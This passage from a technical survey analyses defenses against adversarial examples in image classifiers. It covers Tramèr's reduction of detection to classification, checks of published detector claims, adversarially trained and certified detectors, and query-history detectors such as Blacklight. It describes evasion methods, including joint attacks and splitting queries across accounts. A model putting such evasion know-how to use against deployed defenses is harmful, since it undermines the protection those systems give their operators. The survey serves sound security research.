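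Suppose an attacker beats this detector with some x̂ within ε of x. Then every input within ε/2 of x̂ has the same wrong label. That includes the point halfway between x and x̂, which is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust on x. Tramèr states both directions for any distance metric, although this proof needs a halfway point. One always exists under L2 and L∞, but under L0, two images that differ in a single pixel have nothing halfway between them.

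The detector built by the converse has lower clean accuracy than the original classifier. It accepts a clean image only if the classifier gives the same label to every image within ε/2 of it, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. The CIFAR-10 record holder in Bunzel's list labels 93.6% of images correctly when they are clean and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. If the 75.28% holds against every possible attack, the converse turns this classifier into a detector whose robust accuracy with detection is 75.28% at 16/255. But the detector would also label only 75.28% of clean images correctly. Out of every hundred clean images, it would refuse about 18 that the classifier alone labels correctly.

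In their 2023 work on the cost of rejection, Chen and colleagues built a version that can run. They generalise the construction by rejecting inputs within a radius r of the decision boundary. With an exact search, the robust accuracy with detection at ε is at least the larger of the classifier's robust accuracies at r and at ε − r. Setting r to ε/2 gives the converse above. They also prove that for some data no system can beat their bound.

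Their practical defense, CPR, replaces the exhaustive search with ten steps of projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10 it uses a radius of only about 1.4/255, chosen so that the system rejects about 5% of the clean images it would otherwise label correctly. Against their own adaptive attacks at 8/255, CPR reached about 57% robust accuracy with detection, compared with 50% for similar classifiers that reject low-confidence inputs. By the theorem, this result corresponds to a slow classifier with 57% robust accuracy at 4/255. Ordinary classifiers had already reached 79% at 4/255, so the claim is easy to believe.

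Proofs about the limits of classifiers also apply to detectors, if the proofs hold for slow classifiers too. For some tasks, researchers have proved that any classifier with a low clean error has a robust risk of at least β at distance ε. Any detector with the same clean error must then have a robust risk with detection of at least β at distance 2ε. Tramèr gives the second distance as ε/2, apparently by mistake, since his theorem converts a detector that is robust at one distance into a classifier that is robust at half that distance.

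### Converting a published claim

Few designers report robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr applies his bound to the rates they do report, all taken at one threshold:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + false-negative rate + clean error).

The false-negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses. A system fails on an input if the classifier mislabels the clean version, if the detector flags the clean version, or if an altered copy gets through. Adding the three shares counts some inputs more than once, so the true share of inputs the system handles correctly may be higher than the sum implies, which would make a surprising claim more surprising.

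Many of the designers had measured the false-negative rate only on a few fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as an approximation of the worst case. A detection rate that holds only for the attacks in the paper is of little use to anyone who faces other attacks, though a designer might object that they never claimed more than that.

Raghuram and colleagues tested their 2021 detector against adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-10, their classifier had a clean error of 5%, and the detector missed at most 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4, at a false-positive rate of at most 20%. These three error rates total at most 44%, so robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. The theorem then implies that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. Miller and colleagues' 2019 detector was credited with 75% robust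 accuracy with detection at a budget of 2.9, while the best known classifier reached 30% at half that budget.

A more basic problem with Raghuram and colleagues' MNIST result is that the L2 budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could therefore replace a typical image with a real digit of another class, which a detector should accept.

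The table lists all fourteen detectors. Two appear twice because their designers tested them on two datasets. Attackers who knew about the detectors had already evaded at least six of them. Carlini and Wagner had evaded the detectors of Grosse, of Feinman, and of Hendrycks and Gimpel. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had evaded Roth's log-odds test, the generative classifier of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, and the detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, by Yu and colleagues. The other eight are separate designs by Raghuram, Miller, Yin, Lee, Xu and Jha, each with colleagues, a 2018 design by Ma, Li and colleagues, and a 2019 design by Ma and Liu.

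| Data | Detector | Detector's budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 (at least) | Best classifier at ε/2, 2022 comparison | Compared with 2026 records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Grosse | L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% | No record listed |
| MNIST | Ma, Li and colleagues | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% | No record listed |
| MNIST | Raghuram | L2 8.9 | 74% | 0% | No record listed |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin | L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% | Still higher |
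| CIFAR-10 | Feinman | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% | Unsettled |
| CIFAR-10 | Miller | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% | Probably still higher |
| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram | L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% | Probably still higher |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and Liu | L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% | Still higher |
| CIFAR-10 | Roth | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% | Lower |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% | Still higher |
| CIFAR-10 | Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% | Still higher |
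| ImageNet | Xu | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% | Unsettled |
| ImageNet | Ma and Liu | L∞ 2/255 | 68% | 55% | Probably lower now |
| ImageNet | Jha | L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% | Lower |
| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel | L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% | Still higher |
| ImageNet | Yu | L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% | Unsettled |

Twelve of the fourteen detection claims implied more robustness than the best classifiers of the time had. The exceptions were Roth's and Jha's. Tramèr describes the twelve as implying robustness far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for most of them, but the margin is only 4 points for Grosse's, 7 for Feinman's and 2 for Yu's. His comparison may understate the gaps, because he attacked each classifier with a single method and a fuller set of attacks might have lowered the classifiers' measured robustness.

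### Whether newer classifiers change the verdicts

The classifiers in this comparison date from 2021 or earlier. RobustBench has newer results, but mostly at other budgets. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so a record at a small budget is also an upper limit on the records at larger ones. In July 2026, besides the CIFAR-10 record of 75.28%, Bunzel listed records of 87.28% for CIFAR-10 at L2 0.5 and 62.12% for ImageNet at L∞ 4/255. All three records come from networks that use the method of *MeanSparse* (2024), which blocks small variations of an adversarially trained network's internal features around their average values.

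Five detectors still imply more than any classifier on the leaderboard has achieved:

- Lee's and Li's imply 81% at 10/255 and 80% at 13/255, but no listed CIFAR-10 classifier exceeds 75.28% even at 8/255.
- Yin's implies 90% at an L2 budget of 0.85, where the ceiling is 87.28%.
- Hendrycks and Gimpel's implies 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, where the ceiling is 62.12%.
- Ma and Liu's implies 96% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. None of the robust classifiers listed for L∞ attacks labels more than 95.23% of images correctly even when nobody has altered them.

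The last of these verdicts is the least certain, because the leaderboard ranks those classifiers at 8/255, and a classifier trained for a budget of 2/255 could probably keep more of its clean accuracy.

The ceiling of 87.28% is too high to rule out Miller's or Raghuram's CIFAR-10 claims. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) gives some idea of how quickly accuracy falls as the budget grows. A small network trained for an L2 budget of 0.5 had 67.38% robust accuracy at that budget and 40.74% at 1.0, a loss of about 27 points. To match Miller's figure, the current record holder could lose no more than 12 points between 0.5 and 1.45. To match Raghuram's, it could lose 31 points, but over a fourfold increase in budget. A network trained for the larger budgets would lose accuracy more slowly, but both claims still look doubtful, especially Miller's.

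Feinman's and Yu's margins were so small that a modest improvement in classifiers could erase them. The ImageNet comparison used classifiers from 2019, which are now badly out of date. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes to the architecture and training made classifiers considerably more robust. The benefit was even greater against types of attack not used in training, including L2 attacks, so classifiers may now be able to reach Xu's 67%.

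The top ImageNet classifier on RobustBench probably exceeds the 68% accuracy at 1/255 that Ma and Liu's detector implies. It correctly labels 78.80% of clean images and 62.12% under perturbations of up to 4/255. If its accuracy falls linearly between those points, it is about 75% at 1/255. RobustBench has no MNIST track, so it gives no newer comparison for the three MNIST rows.

These changes do little to help the detectors. Attackers who knew about Feinman's and Yu's detectors have already defeated them, regardless of what the best classifiers can now do. Comparing with today's records is also slightly unfair to the check, because the theorem's construction uses the detector as it stands and needs no further training data. The proper comparison is with a classifier trained on the same data. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 classifiers on the L∞ leaderboard used additional data, but the one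 Tramèr chose did not.

### How far to trust the check

The theorem proves that if one of the twelve claims is true, a certain slow classifier is also very robust. It doesn't prove that any of the claims is false. A recipe for building a robust classifier without new data would be surprising, though the existence of a robust classifier would not, since people easily recognise slightly altered pictures. Tramèr compares this to a warning sign that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described for doubtful mathematical breakthroughs: the method would also yield something much stronger that its authors never discuss. None of the fourteen papers claims a breakthrough in robust classification.

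The argument depends on whether unlimited computing at test time would make robust classification much easier. If it would, a slow classifier that beats the records is no reason to doubt the detector. Tramèr says he doesn't know, but he thinks a lack of data is the more likely obstacle. For one artificial task, Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that a more robust classifier needs more data, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images. The networks can therefore fit the data they have but lack robustness on new images. The slow classifier also gets its extra computing only at test time, after the detector has been trained in the ordinary way.

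*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives some evidence on the other side. It constructs a task for which a robust classifier exists but is computationally hard to learn, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The classifier tolerates changes about as large as the examples themselves. For a task like this, a good detector could exist even though nobody can train a good classifier in a reasonable time. Tramèr replies that such tasks are unnatural, and that human vision shows there must be an efficient way to recognise natural images robustly. This is a reasonable reply for photographs, but it isn't conclusive, because Bubeck and colleagues' task also has a robust classifier and the difficulty lies in learning it.

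More recent work also suggests that computing power matters more during training than Tramèr supposed. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimated how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with the size of the network and the amount of training data, much of it synthetic. By its estimates, matching human performance would take an impractical amount of computing, which implies that computing is at least part of the obstacle. This finding weakens the general argument, but it doesn't show that the slow classifier's search would help, because it concerns training and the classifier searches only at test time.

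Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove an equivalence that involves no slow search, but for a different pair of defenses. Their detector flags a batch of inputs when the model would get too many of them wrong. Their mitigator returns its own answers and may also flag the batch, so a detector can serve as a mitigator by returning the model's answers along with its flag. The classifier in Tramèr's theorem must answer every input, so it needs the search to find answers for the inputs that the detector rejects.

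Gluch and Goldwasser turn a mitigator into a detector by flagging the batch when the mitigator's answers differ too much from the model's. That works for classification, where each input has one right answer. When a model generates text, two good models may answer the same prompt differently, so the comparison would constantly raise false alarms. Under several cryptographic assumptions, they construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Applying a check based on classification to generative models would therefore be risky.

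The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. This excludes adversarial patches, where the attacker may change one small region of the image as much as they like. A patch's size is usually the number of adjoining pixels it covers. Suppose an attacker puts a 25-pixel patch in one corner of an image and then another in the opposite corner. Each change has size 25, but together they don't form a single patch of size 50 or any other small size, so the last step of the proof fails. The theorem doesn't cover stateful detectors either, because their answer to an input depends on earlier queries.

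The check also doesn't work for claims stated only as an AUC, because many pairs of error rates are compatible with one AUC. Some designers publish only an AUC, which partly determined which detectors Tramèr could include among his fourteen.

A claim that passes the check may still be wrong. Informed attackers had already beaten six of the detectors in the table, and the check casts doubt on five of them but passes the sixth, the log-odds test. The 66% claimed for the log-odds test at 8/255 was modest compared with the 79% that classifiers had reached at 4/255, but attackers who imitated the scores of ordinary images reduced its detection rate to zero.

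Even that pass depends on which results go into the formula. Hosseini and colleagues ran the log-odds test on a different network at the same budget. It flagged 96.6% of detector-unaware attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, and the classifier's clean error was 7.3%. With these results, the formula gives 1 − (1% + 3.4% + 7.3%) = 88.3%, which is above 79%, so the same detector fails.

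## Detectors trained against evasion and detectors with proofs

Designers built most of the broken detectors without using any attack aimed at the detector. The obvious response is to train the detector on attacks that try to evade it, much as adversarial training does for a classifier. A designer can also train the classifier itself to refuse some inputs, or prove that no change within the attacker's budget can cause an undetected wrong label.

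### Training on joint attacks

In 2017, alongside the ordinary detector that Carlini and Wagner broke, Metzen and colleagues trained a detector against evasion, which they called a dynamic detector. For each batch of training images, they ran their joint attack against the current detector, altering each image with probability one half. They drew σ, which sets the balance between fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, at random between 0 and 1. They then updated the detector and attacked the new version in the next batch. They expected that training might oscillate, but it settled without careful tuning.

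They tested the detector on CIFAR-10, with a 32-layer residual network that labelled 91.3% of clean images correctly. The L∞ budget was 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. The detector was more than 70% accurate, but they did not measure this at a fixed false-positive rate. If half the test images were attacks and the detector flagged 5% of the clean ones, 70% accuracy would mean it caught only 45% of attacks.

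The attack was also fairly weak. Each step changes a pixel by

0.25 · [ (1 − σ) · sign(g_cls) + σ · sign(g_det) ],

where g_cls and g_det are the gradients of the classifier's and the detector's errors. At σ = 0.3, a pixel moves by 0.25 when the two signs agree and by 0.1 in the classifier's direction when they disagree. For any σ below one half, no pixel ever moves against the classifier's gradient to get past the detector, even after the classifier is already wrong. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the training may leave blind spots that are irregular and hard for gradient descent to find. That would protect against gradient descent, but the blind spots would still exist.

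Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, use stronger attacks in the same kind of loop. Their method, RADAR, leaves the classifier f unchanged and trains a separate detector g with weights φ to solve

min_φ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ( L_cls(f(x + δ), y) + L_det(g_φ(x + δ), adversarial) ) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for a change δ that raises both losses, and the outer minimum is the detector's training against what the search finds. Because the two losses can conflict, Lapid and colleagues run the search with orthogonal gradient descent, the method that had beaten the honeypot. They first train the detector for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on attacks built without regard to the detector. For another 20 epochs, they generate new attacks on each batch of 32 images and train on the clean and attacked copies together.

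The tests of RADAR covered six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and attacks of 100 steps. At a 5% false-positive rate, orthogonal attacks on the CIFAR-10 detectors succeeded 84% of the time on average before RADAR and 1% afterwards. On the other two datasets, success fell from 98% to about zero. Selective attacks gave nearly the same results.

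There are several reasons to doubt these remarkable figures. Lapid and colleagues report that detection generally improves as the budget grows. Detection could not improve this way against a perfect attack, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make any of the smaller changes. Across all the budgets they tried on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, orthogonal attacks succeeded up to 17% of the time, but at 16/255 the highest rate was 5%. If the 17% came from a smaller budget, as the trend suggests, the worst-case rate for that detector at 16/255 is also at least 17%.

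The step size may be part of the problem. It was 0.03, nearly half the budget of 0.063, so each step moved colour values by seven or eight levels out of 255, which is too much for fine adjustments. After RADAR training, the attacker's loss levelled off within a few steps at a much higher value than before. Lapid and colleagues take this as evidence of resilience, but the loss would look the same if the attack had got stuck. Their printed formula for the orthogonal step also subtracts the wrong projection, as does the one Bryniarski and colleagues printed. The mistake may be only in the text, since Lapid and colleagues' code evidently worked against detectors without RADAR training.

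The result also fails Tramèr's check. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, a 50-layer residual network, has a clean error of 6.6%, and no orthogonal attack on its detector succeeded. With 5% false positives, its robust accuracy with detection at 16/255 would therefore be at least 88.4%. The theorem would then imply that a slow classifier exists with the same robust accuracy at 8/255, about 13 points above the 2026 record.

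At a 5% false-positive rate, the system refuses about one clean image in twenty, although Lapid and colleagues say there is no trade-off with clean accuracy because the classifier does not change. They also compare RADAR's robust accuracy of 99.8% at 8/255 with 0% for the honeypot, Dense Layer Analysis and SID. The figures for these three older detectors are 100% minus the attack success rates that Bryniarski and colleagues published. Outsiders tuned those attacks to beat the older detectors, whereas RADAR's own designers ran the attacks on RADAR.

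### A verifier trained with signatures

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, train a second classifier, the verifier, to check the original classifier's answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the original. The system rejects an image when the verifier's probability for the original classifier's label falls below a threshold. Each label has its own threshold, set on held-out clean images so that the false-positive rate is about 5%.

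To make the training attacks harder to detect, they first build a signature for each class. It consists of the usual values of up to 256 internal activations that best separate genuine members of the class from adversarial images with the same label. Then, for each training image with true label y, they pick a wrong label r and search for a nearby image u that minimises

CE(f(u), r) − CE(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r).

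CE is the usual classification loss, f is the original classifier, g is the verifier, and G is a penalty that grows as the activations of u move away from the signature of r. The search takes seven steps of 2/255 within an L∞ limit of 8/255. Vashagh and Razavi-Far then train the verifier to assign the true label to both the clean and the altered image, while keeping its outputs on clean images close to the original classifier's. They use half the training images for this, another 20% for the signatures, and the rest to choose the final version and set the thresholds.

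The tests used an 18-layer residual network and three training runs per dataset. Each test used 1,000 adversarial examples that had already fooled the classifier, and the table gives the average share that the detector missed.

| Data | Joint attack, L∞ 8/255 | Joint attack, L2 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 37.6% |

The detector did almost as well against two L∞ attacks it had not been trained on as against the one it had. The L2 attack makes a different type of change, and the detector missed nearly all of it on two datasets. The size of the change probably matters as well as its type. On a 32 × 32 colour picture, an L∞ change of 8/255 has an L2 size of at most 1.74, so an L2 budget of 3.0 allows much larger changes than the detector had trained on. On STL-10's 96 × 96 pictures, the corresponding limit is 5.2, so the L2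 attack had a smaller maximum size than the training attacks.

Training on joint attacks accounts for nearly all the benefit. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, leaving it out raised the share of attacks let through from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made detection slightly worse. The CIFAR-10 detector let through 57.2% of the L∞ attacks with them and 51.1% without them.

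The training attack's second term rewards images for which the verifier no longer predicts the true label, but the detector passes an image only if the verifier supports the label r. If the verifier assigns an image to a class other than r or the true label, the image satisfies the term, but the detector still rejects it. Replacing the term with one that raises the verifier's probability for r might give more useful training examples.

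A detector that lets through 57% of successful attacks leaves the system with at most about 43% robust accuracy with detection. This result is plausible, because Tramèr's theorem implies only that a slow classifier with 43% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, and ordinary classifiers had already reached 79%. But it is not very useful, because the average CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench had 53.44% robust accuracy at 8/255 without rejecting any inputs.

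The results for all three detectors come from their designers' own attacks. Hosseini and colleagues retrained their detector for 25 rounds, and a new attack still got past it about 97% of the time. This is the closest thing to an outside test of the approach, but their detector took only a classifier's scores as input, so it had much less information than a network that takes the whole image. A re-test of RADAR could begin with smaller steps. It could also start each search at 16/255 from the best image found at a smaller budget, which alone would keep the attack's success rate from falling as the budget grows.

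### Classifiers trained to refuse

A designer can avoid a separate detector by training the classifier to be unsure about altered images. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which Stutz and colleagues published in 2020, does this by changing the training targets. For an unaltered image of a cat, the target is a probability of 1 for "cat". As the alteration grows, the target moves towards equal probabilities for all classes, or a tenth each if there are ten. The system then rejects any image whose top probability is below a threshold, so an attack has to make the classifier give a wrong label a probability above that threshold.

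Pang and colleagues' rectified rejection, from 2021, corrects the classifier's confidence instead. The probability a classifier gives to the true label would be a good guide to whether to trust its prediction, but the true label is unknown at test time. Pang and colleagues therefore train an extra output to estimate the ratio of that probability to the top one, and multiply the top probability by the estimate. Suppose an altered image of a cat gets 0.9 for "truck" and 0.05 for "cat". The correct ratio is about 0.056, so an accurate estimate lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.05, and the system rejects the image. On a correctly classified image, the correct ratio is 1 and the confidence doesn't change. The method's weakness is that an attacker can also target the neural network that produces the estimate.

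Tests of such classifiers need attacks that take refusal into account. An ordinary attack may raise a wrong label's score above the true label's and still end in a refusal, for instance if the true label scores 6.5, the wrong one 7 and "abstain" 7.5. Laidlaw and Feizi found this problem with DeepFool, an attack that treats each decision boundary as a straight line and steps across the nearest. Their modified version approximates two boundaries for every wrong label, one separating it from the true label and one separating it from "abstain", and looks for a step that crosses both.

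### Whether refusing a barely changed image is an error

Robust accuracy with detection lets a system refuse a barely changed image without penalty. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues objected to this because changes of 0.02 or less could make CCAT refuse 99.30% of MNIST images. If refusing images changed by up to slightly more than 0.02 counts as an error, CCAT's score against changes of up to 0.4 falls from 75.50% to at most 0.70%.

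The case for the lenient rule is that nobody alters an image by accident in exactly the worst direction, so refusing such an image has probably caught an attacker. The 99.30% concerns the worst small change for each image, and random camera noise of the same size need not trigger a refusal. The case for the strict rule is that the attacker may want the system to refuse. The lenient score describes the system fairly if a human reviewer can look at each flagged image in time, but not if a refusal stops a vehicle or closes a checkpoint.

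*Robust Privacy* (2026) applies robust classifiers to protecting personal data. Its classifiers abstain when they cannot certify their top label with enough confidence. The paper counts these abstentions when it reports certified distances, because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. But when it tests attacks that try to extract private information, it makes the classifier always return a label. Otherwise an attack could fail simply because the classifier abstained, and that failure would count as a success for the defense. A tester of detectors can likewise switch off rejection to see how much of the robustness remains.

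### What a certified detector proves

A certified detector comes with a proof that covers every change within the budget, including changes that no existing attack would find. In 2021, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, gave a classifier an extra "abstain" class and extended a standard proof method to cover it. Let z_y, z_a and z_k be the scores for the true label, "abstain" and a wrong label k. The proof has to establish, for every wrong label k, that

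min over all allowed changes of max( z_y − z_k , z_a − z_k ) ≥ 0.

For any attack within the budget, the true label or "abstain" then scores at least as high as every wrong label. A network that always abstains also meets this condition, so a certified figure has to come with the error on clean images.

Nobody can try every change, so the method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each number in the network. Suppose two pixel values are 0.5 and 0.3, and each may rise or fall by up to 0.1. A unit that doubles the first and subtracts the second gives 0.7 when neither pixel changes. Its lowest possible value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4, and its highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. The ranges from one layer become the inputs to the next, until the method has ranges for the values that determine the final scores. This takes only about twice as much computation as classifying the image.

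The ranges always cover every possible value, but they are often wider than necessary. For example, suppose two units compute the same value, with a range from 0.4 to 1.0. Their difference is always 0, but the method treats them as independent and gives the difference a range from −0.6 to 0.6. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the proof can fail for an image that no attack could affect. Sheikholeslami and colleagues therefore include the ranges in the training loss, which favours networks whose ranges stay narrow.

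The proof needs one more step to handle the "abstain" class, because the true label may win after some changes and "abstain" after others. Suppose the true label leads a wrong label by 3 points after one change, while "abstain" trails the wrong label by 1. After another change, "abstain" leads by 3 and the true label trails by 1. Neither stays ahead, but their average lead is 1 both times. The larger of two numbers is never below their average, so at least one of them is ahead of the wrong label each time. The proof requires a weighted average of the two leads that stays at or above zero over the whole range of changes.

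Tramèr compares the results on CIFAR-10 with those of Zhang and colleagues' certified classifier, which never abstains. The last column comes from the clean errors in Sheikholeslami and colleagues' abstract.

| L∞ budget ε | Certified detector at ε | Certified classifier at ε/2 | Detector's accuracy on clean images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% | 44.4% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% | 33.6% |

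The abstract gives a certified error just under 63.63% at 8/255, which means a certified accuracy closer to 36% than 37%. The detector tolerates twice the change at nearly the same accuracy, which matches the factor of two in Tramèr's theorem. Tramèr cautions that the theorem is less informative here, because a robust classifier can be certified, given enough time, by checking every image within the perturbation budget. A slow classifier with a better certified score would therefore not be surprising.

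At an equal budget of 8/255, the certified classifier in the table has 33% and the certified detector 37%, so the option to refuse added about four percentage points. Clean accuracy is a more serious limit. At 16/255, the detector correctly labels only a third of clean images, though its guarantee covers almost all of those.

Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, improved on this by using several "abstain" classes, since one class may not cover every kind of adversarial image. At first, training assigned most adversarial images to a few of these classes, and a small network with ten abstain classes did worse than one with a single class. They solved this problem by adding a penalty for unused classes. Compared with a single class, certified accuracy rose by more than 5 points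 on CIFAR-10, from a starting figure in the thirties, and by more than 2 points on MNIST.

A certified classifier without an "abstain" class can also act as a detector if it rejects any image whose label it cannot certify. This rule is a practical version of Tramèr's converse. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes a classifier that can detect every adversarial example within its budget this way, though it may also flag some ordinary images. No valid proof can certify a wrong label for an altered image, because the correctly labelled original lies within the budget.

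### A measured score and a proved one

On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, RADAR's results imply at least 88% robust accuracy with detection if no attack is stronger than those its designers tried, while Sheikholeslami and colleagues proved 32%. Stronger attacks can only lower RADAR's figure. The certified figure can only rise with better proofs, and Baharlouei and colleagues raised it by 1 to 2 points by checking the same networks with β-CROWN, a slower method that gives tighter ranges. Neither figure is good enough for many uses, since a system with 32% certified accuracy gets most clean images wrong.

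A certificate also covers only the changes in its budget. An L∞ certificate at 8/255 does not cover an attacker who moves a single colour value by half its range, although an L2 budget of 0.5 would allow that. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) presents the Shadow Attack, which exploits this gap by making changes that are large by the usual distances but still look natural, and that move the image deep into the region of a wrong label. In one ImageNet example, the altered image received a wrong label with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. The proof was valid because every image within 0.24 of the altered one received the same wrong label. A detector that rejects images whose certified radius is below a threshold would have accepted the altered image and rejected the original at any threshold between 0.13 and 0.24.

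Designers can report both an attack result and a proven bound for the same system. Baharlouei and colleagues also attacked their MNIST network with projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.4. The attack succeeded 3.91% of the time, compared with 4.15% against Sheikholeslami and colleagues' single "abstain" class and 11.35% against an adversarially trained classifier that cannot abstain. The attack gives an upper limit on robustness and the proof gives a lower one, so the true value lies between them. RADAR has no proof, so its proven lower limit is zero.

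## Blacklight and other detectors that watch the query history

Most of the joint attacks described so far use the gradients of the classifier and the detector, so the attacker needs a copy of both. An attacker targeting a classifier on a company's server can only send images and read the answers, and the company can record every image.

### Why an attacker's queries look alike

Without the gradient, an attacker has to find out by trial which changes to an image help. NES (natural evolution strategies), a common attack of this kind, adds random noise to the current image x and estimates the gradient as

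g = (1 / σn) Σ L(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ, for i = 1 to n,

where uᵢ is a random noise pattern, σ sets its size and L is the loss. Suppose the attacker tries one pattern u and its opposite −u with σ = 0.1, and the losses are 2.3 and 2.1. The estimate is (2.3u − 2.1u) / 0.2 = u, so moving the image along u should raise the loss. With many patterns, the average points roughly along the true gradient.

The noise is normally very small, because the slope some distance from x may differ from the slope at x. Chen and colleagues ran NES with its default σ of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 colour scale. Their server returned only labels, so the attack also had to estimate the score of each noisy copy by querying 50 points around it and counting the labels. It needed an average of 325,200 queries per adversarial example on CIFAR-10. The Boundary attack, which starts from an image with the wrong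 label and follows the edge of that label's region towards the victim's picture, needed 14,720.

Many label-only attacks also search for that edge by repeatedly halving the distance between two images, so the last queries of each search are nearly identical. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that, on ImageNet, consecutive queries in the attacks they examined were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary photographs.

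### The original detector and the problem of many accounts

A stateful detector has a feature extractor, a query store, a similarity measure and an action that follows a collision, such as rejecting the query or closing the account.

Chen and colleagues' extractor is a neural network that turns an image into 256 numbers, its encoding. They trained it on pairs of images with the loss

‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²).

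Here eᵢ and eₚ are the encodings of an image and a slightly rotated, shifted or otherwise altered copy, and eⱼ and eₙ are the encodings of two different images. The first term pulls the encodings of the image and its copy together. The second pushes the encodings of the different images apart until the distance between them reaches √10, where the term becomes zero.

The detector computes the mean distance from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbours among the same account's earlier queries, so an account can send 50 queries before any detection is possible. Using more neighbours allowed a stricter threshold at the same false-positive rate, but the gain was small beyond 50. The NES attack caused 6,377 detections, one for every 51 queries, which is the highest rate the design allows.

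After a detection, the company closes the account and the attacker has to open another. Chen and colleagues assume that each account requires something such as a phone number or a valid credit card. The Boundary attack would use up 288 accounts. Whether that stops an attacker depends on the price of an account, and Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) argue in the published version of *Blacklight* that fake accounts are cheap and common. In their example, an attack needed 328 queries, and the detector stopped 6 of them while the classifier answered the rest. An attacker who knows the limit could also avoid detection by sending only 30 queries from each account.

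The company could compare each query with those from all accounts, but Chen and colleagues' similarity measure is too slow for that. Li and colleagues found that comparing a query with a million stored CIFAR-10 images took about 240 times as long as classifying it.

### Blacklight's fingerprints

Blacklight, whose designers include Shan and Wenger from the honeypot work, replaces the encoder with a much faster comparison. It rounds the colour values so that tiny changes usually disappear, then lays them out in a single row and slides a window of 20 values along it one place at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 windows. Blacklight applies a one-way hash function to each window, turning its contents into a number that nobody can easily convert back. It keeps 50 of these numbers, always from the same end of the numerical order, as the image's fingerprint.

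Two nearly identical images share most of their windows, so they also share most of their hashes and most of the 50 hashes kept as the fingerprint. Blacklight rejects a query if its fingerprint shares more than half its hashes with any stored fingerprint. The hash includes a secret random value, so an attacker who knows the method still cannot calculate which windows will be in the fingerprint. A lookup table finds matching hashes quickly, whereas comparing one ImageNet photograph directly with a million others took 23 minutes on a six-core server.

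All accounts share one store, so opening a new account does not help the attacker. Li and colleagues chose to reject queries instead of closing accounts so that an ordinary customer loses only one answer to a false alarm. They also considered returning misleading answers, but this takes more computation, and the defender must avoid giving an attacker a correct answer by accident.

The published version of the Blacklight paper reports tests against eight attacks. Blacklight detected seven of them within 2 to 9 queries and the Boundary attack within 50 on average. It flagged more than 90% of the queries in every attack except Boundary. No attack succeeded, even when the attacker continued after rejections.

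*AdvQDet* (2024) points out that a longer query history makes detection more reliable but takes more storage. Because the history cannot grow forever, Blacklight's operator clears it every day or two. Blacklight's designers say that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest attack.

Two other detectors combine the same parts differently. PIHA, a 2023 design by Choi, Shin and Choi, uses a perceptual hash, which is meant to stay the same when a picture changes slightly. PIHA smooths the image, converts its colours to a different format, and records for each block how pixels compare in brightness with their neighbours. IIoT-SDA protects a malware classifier for industrial devices. It arranges a program's bytes in a grid, as if they were pixels, and passes the grid through an encoder. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*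 (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) compares all four designs.

| Detector | Feature extractor | Query store | Compares with | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Neural encoder | One per account | 50 nearest queries | Closes the account |
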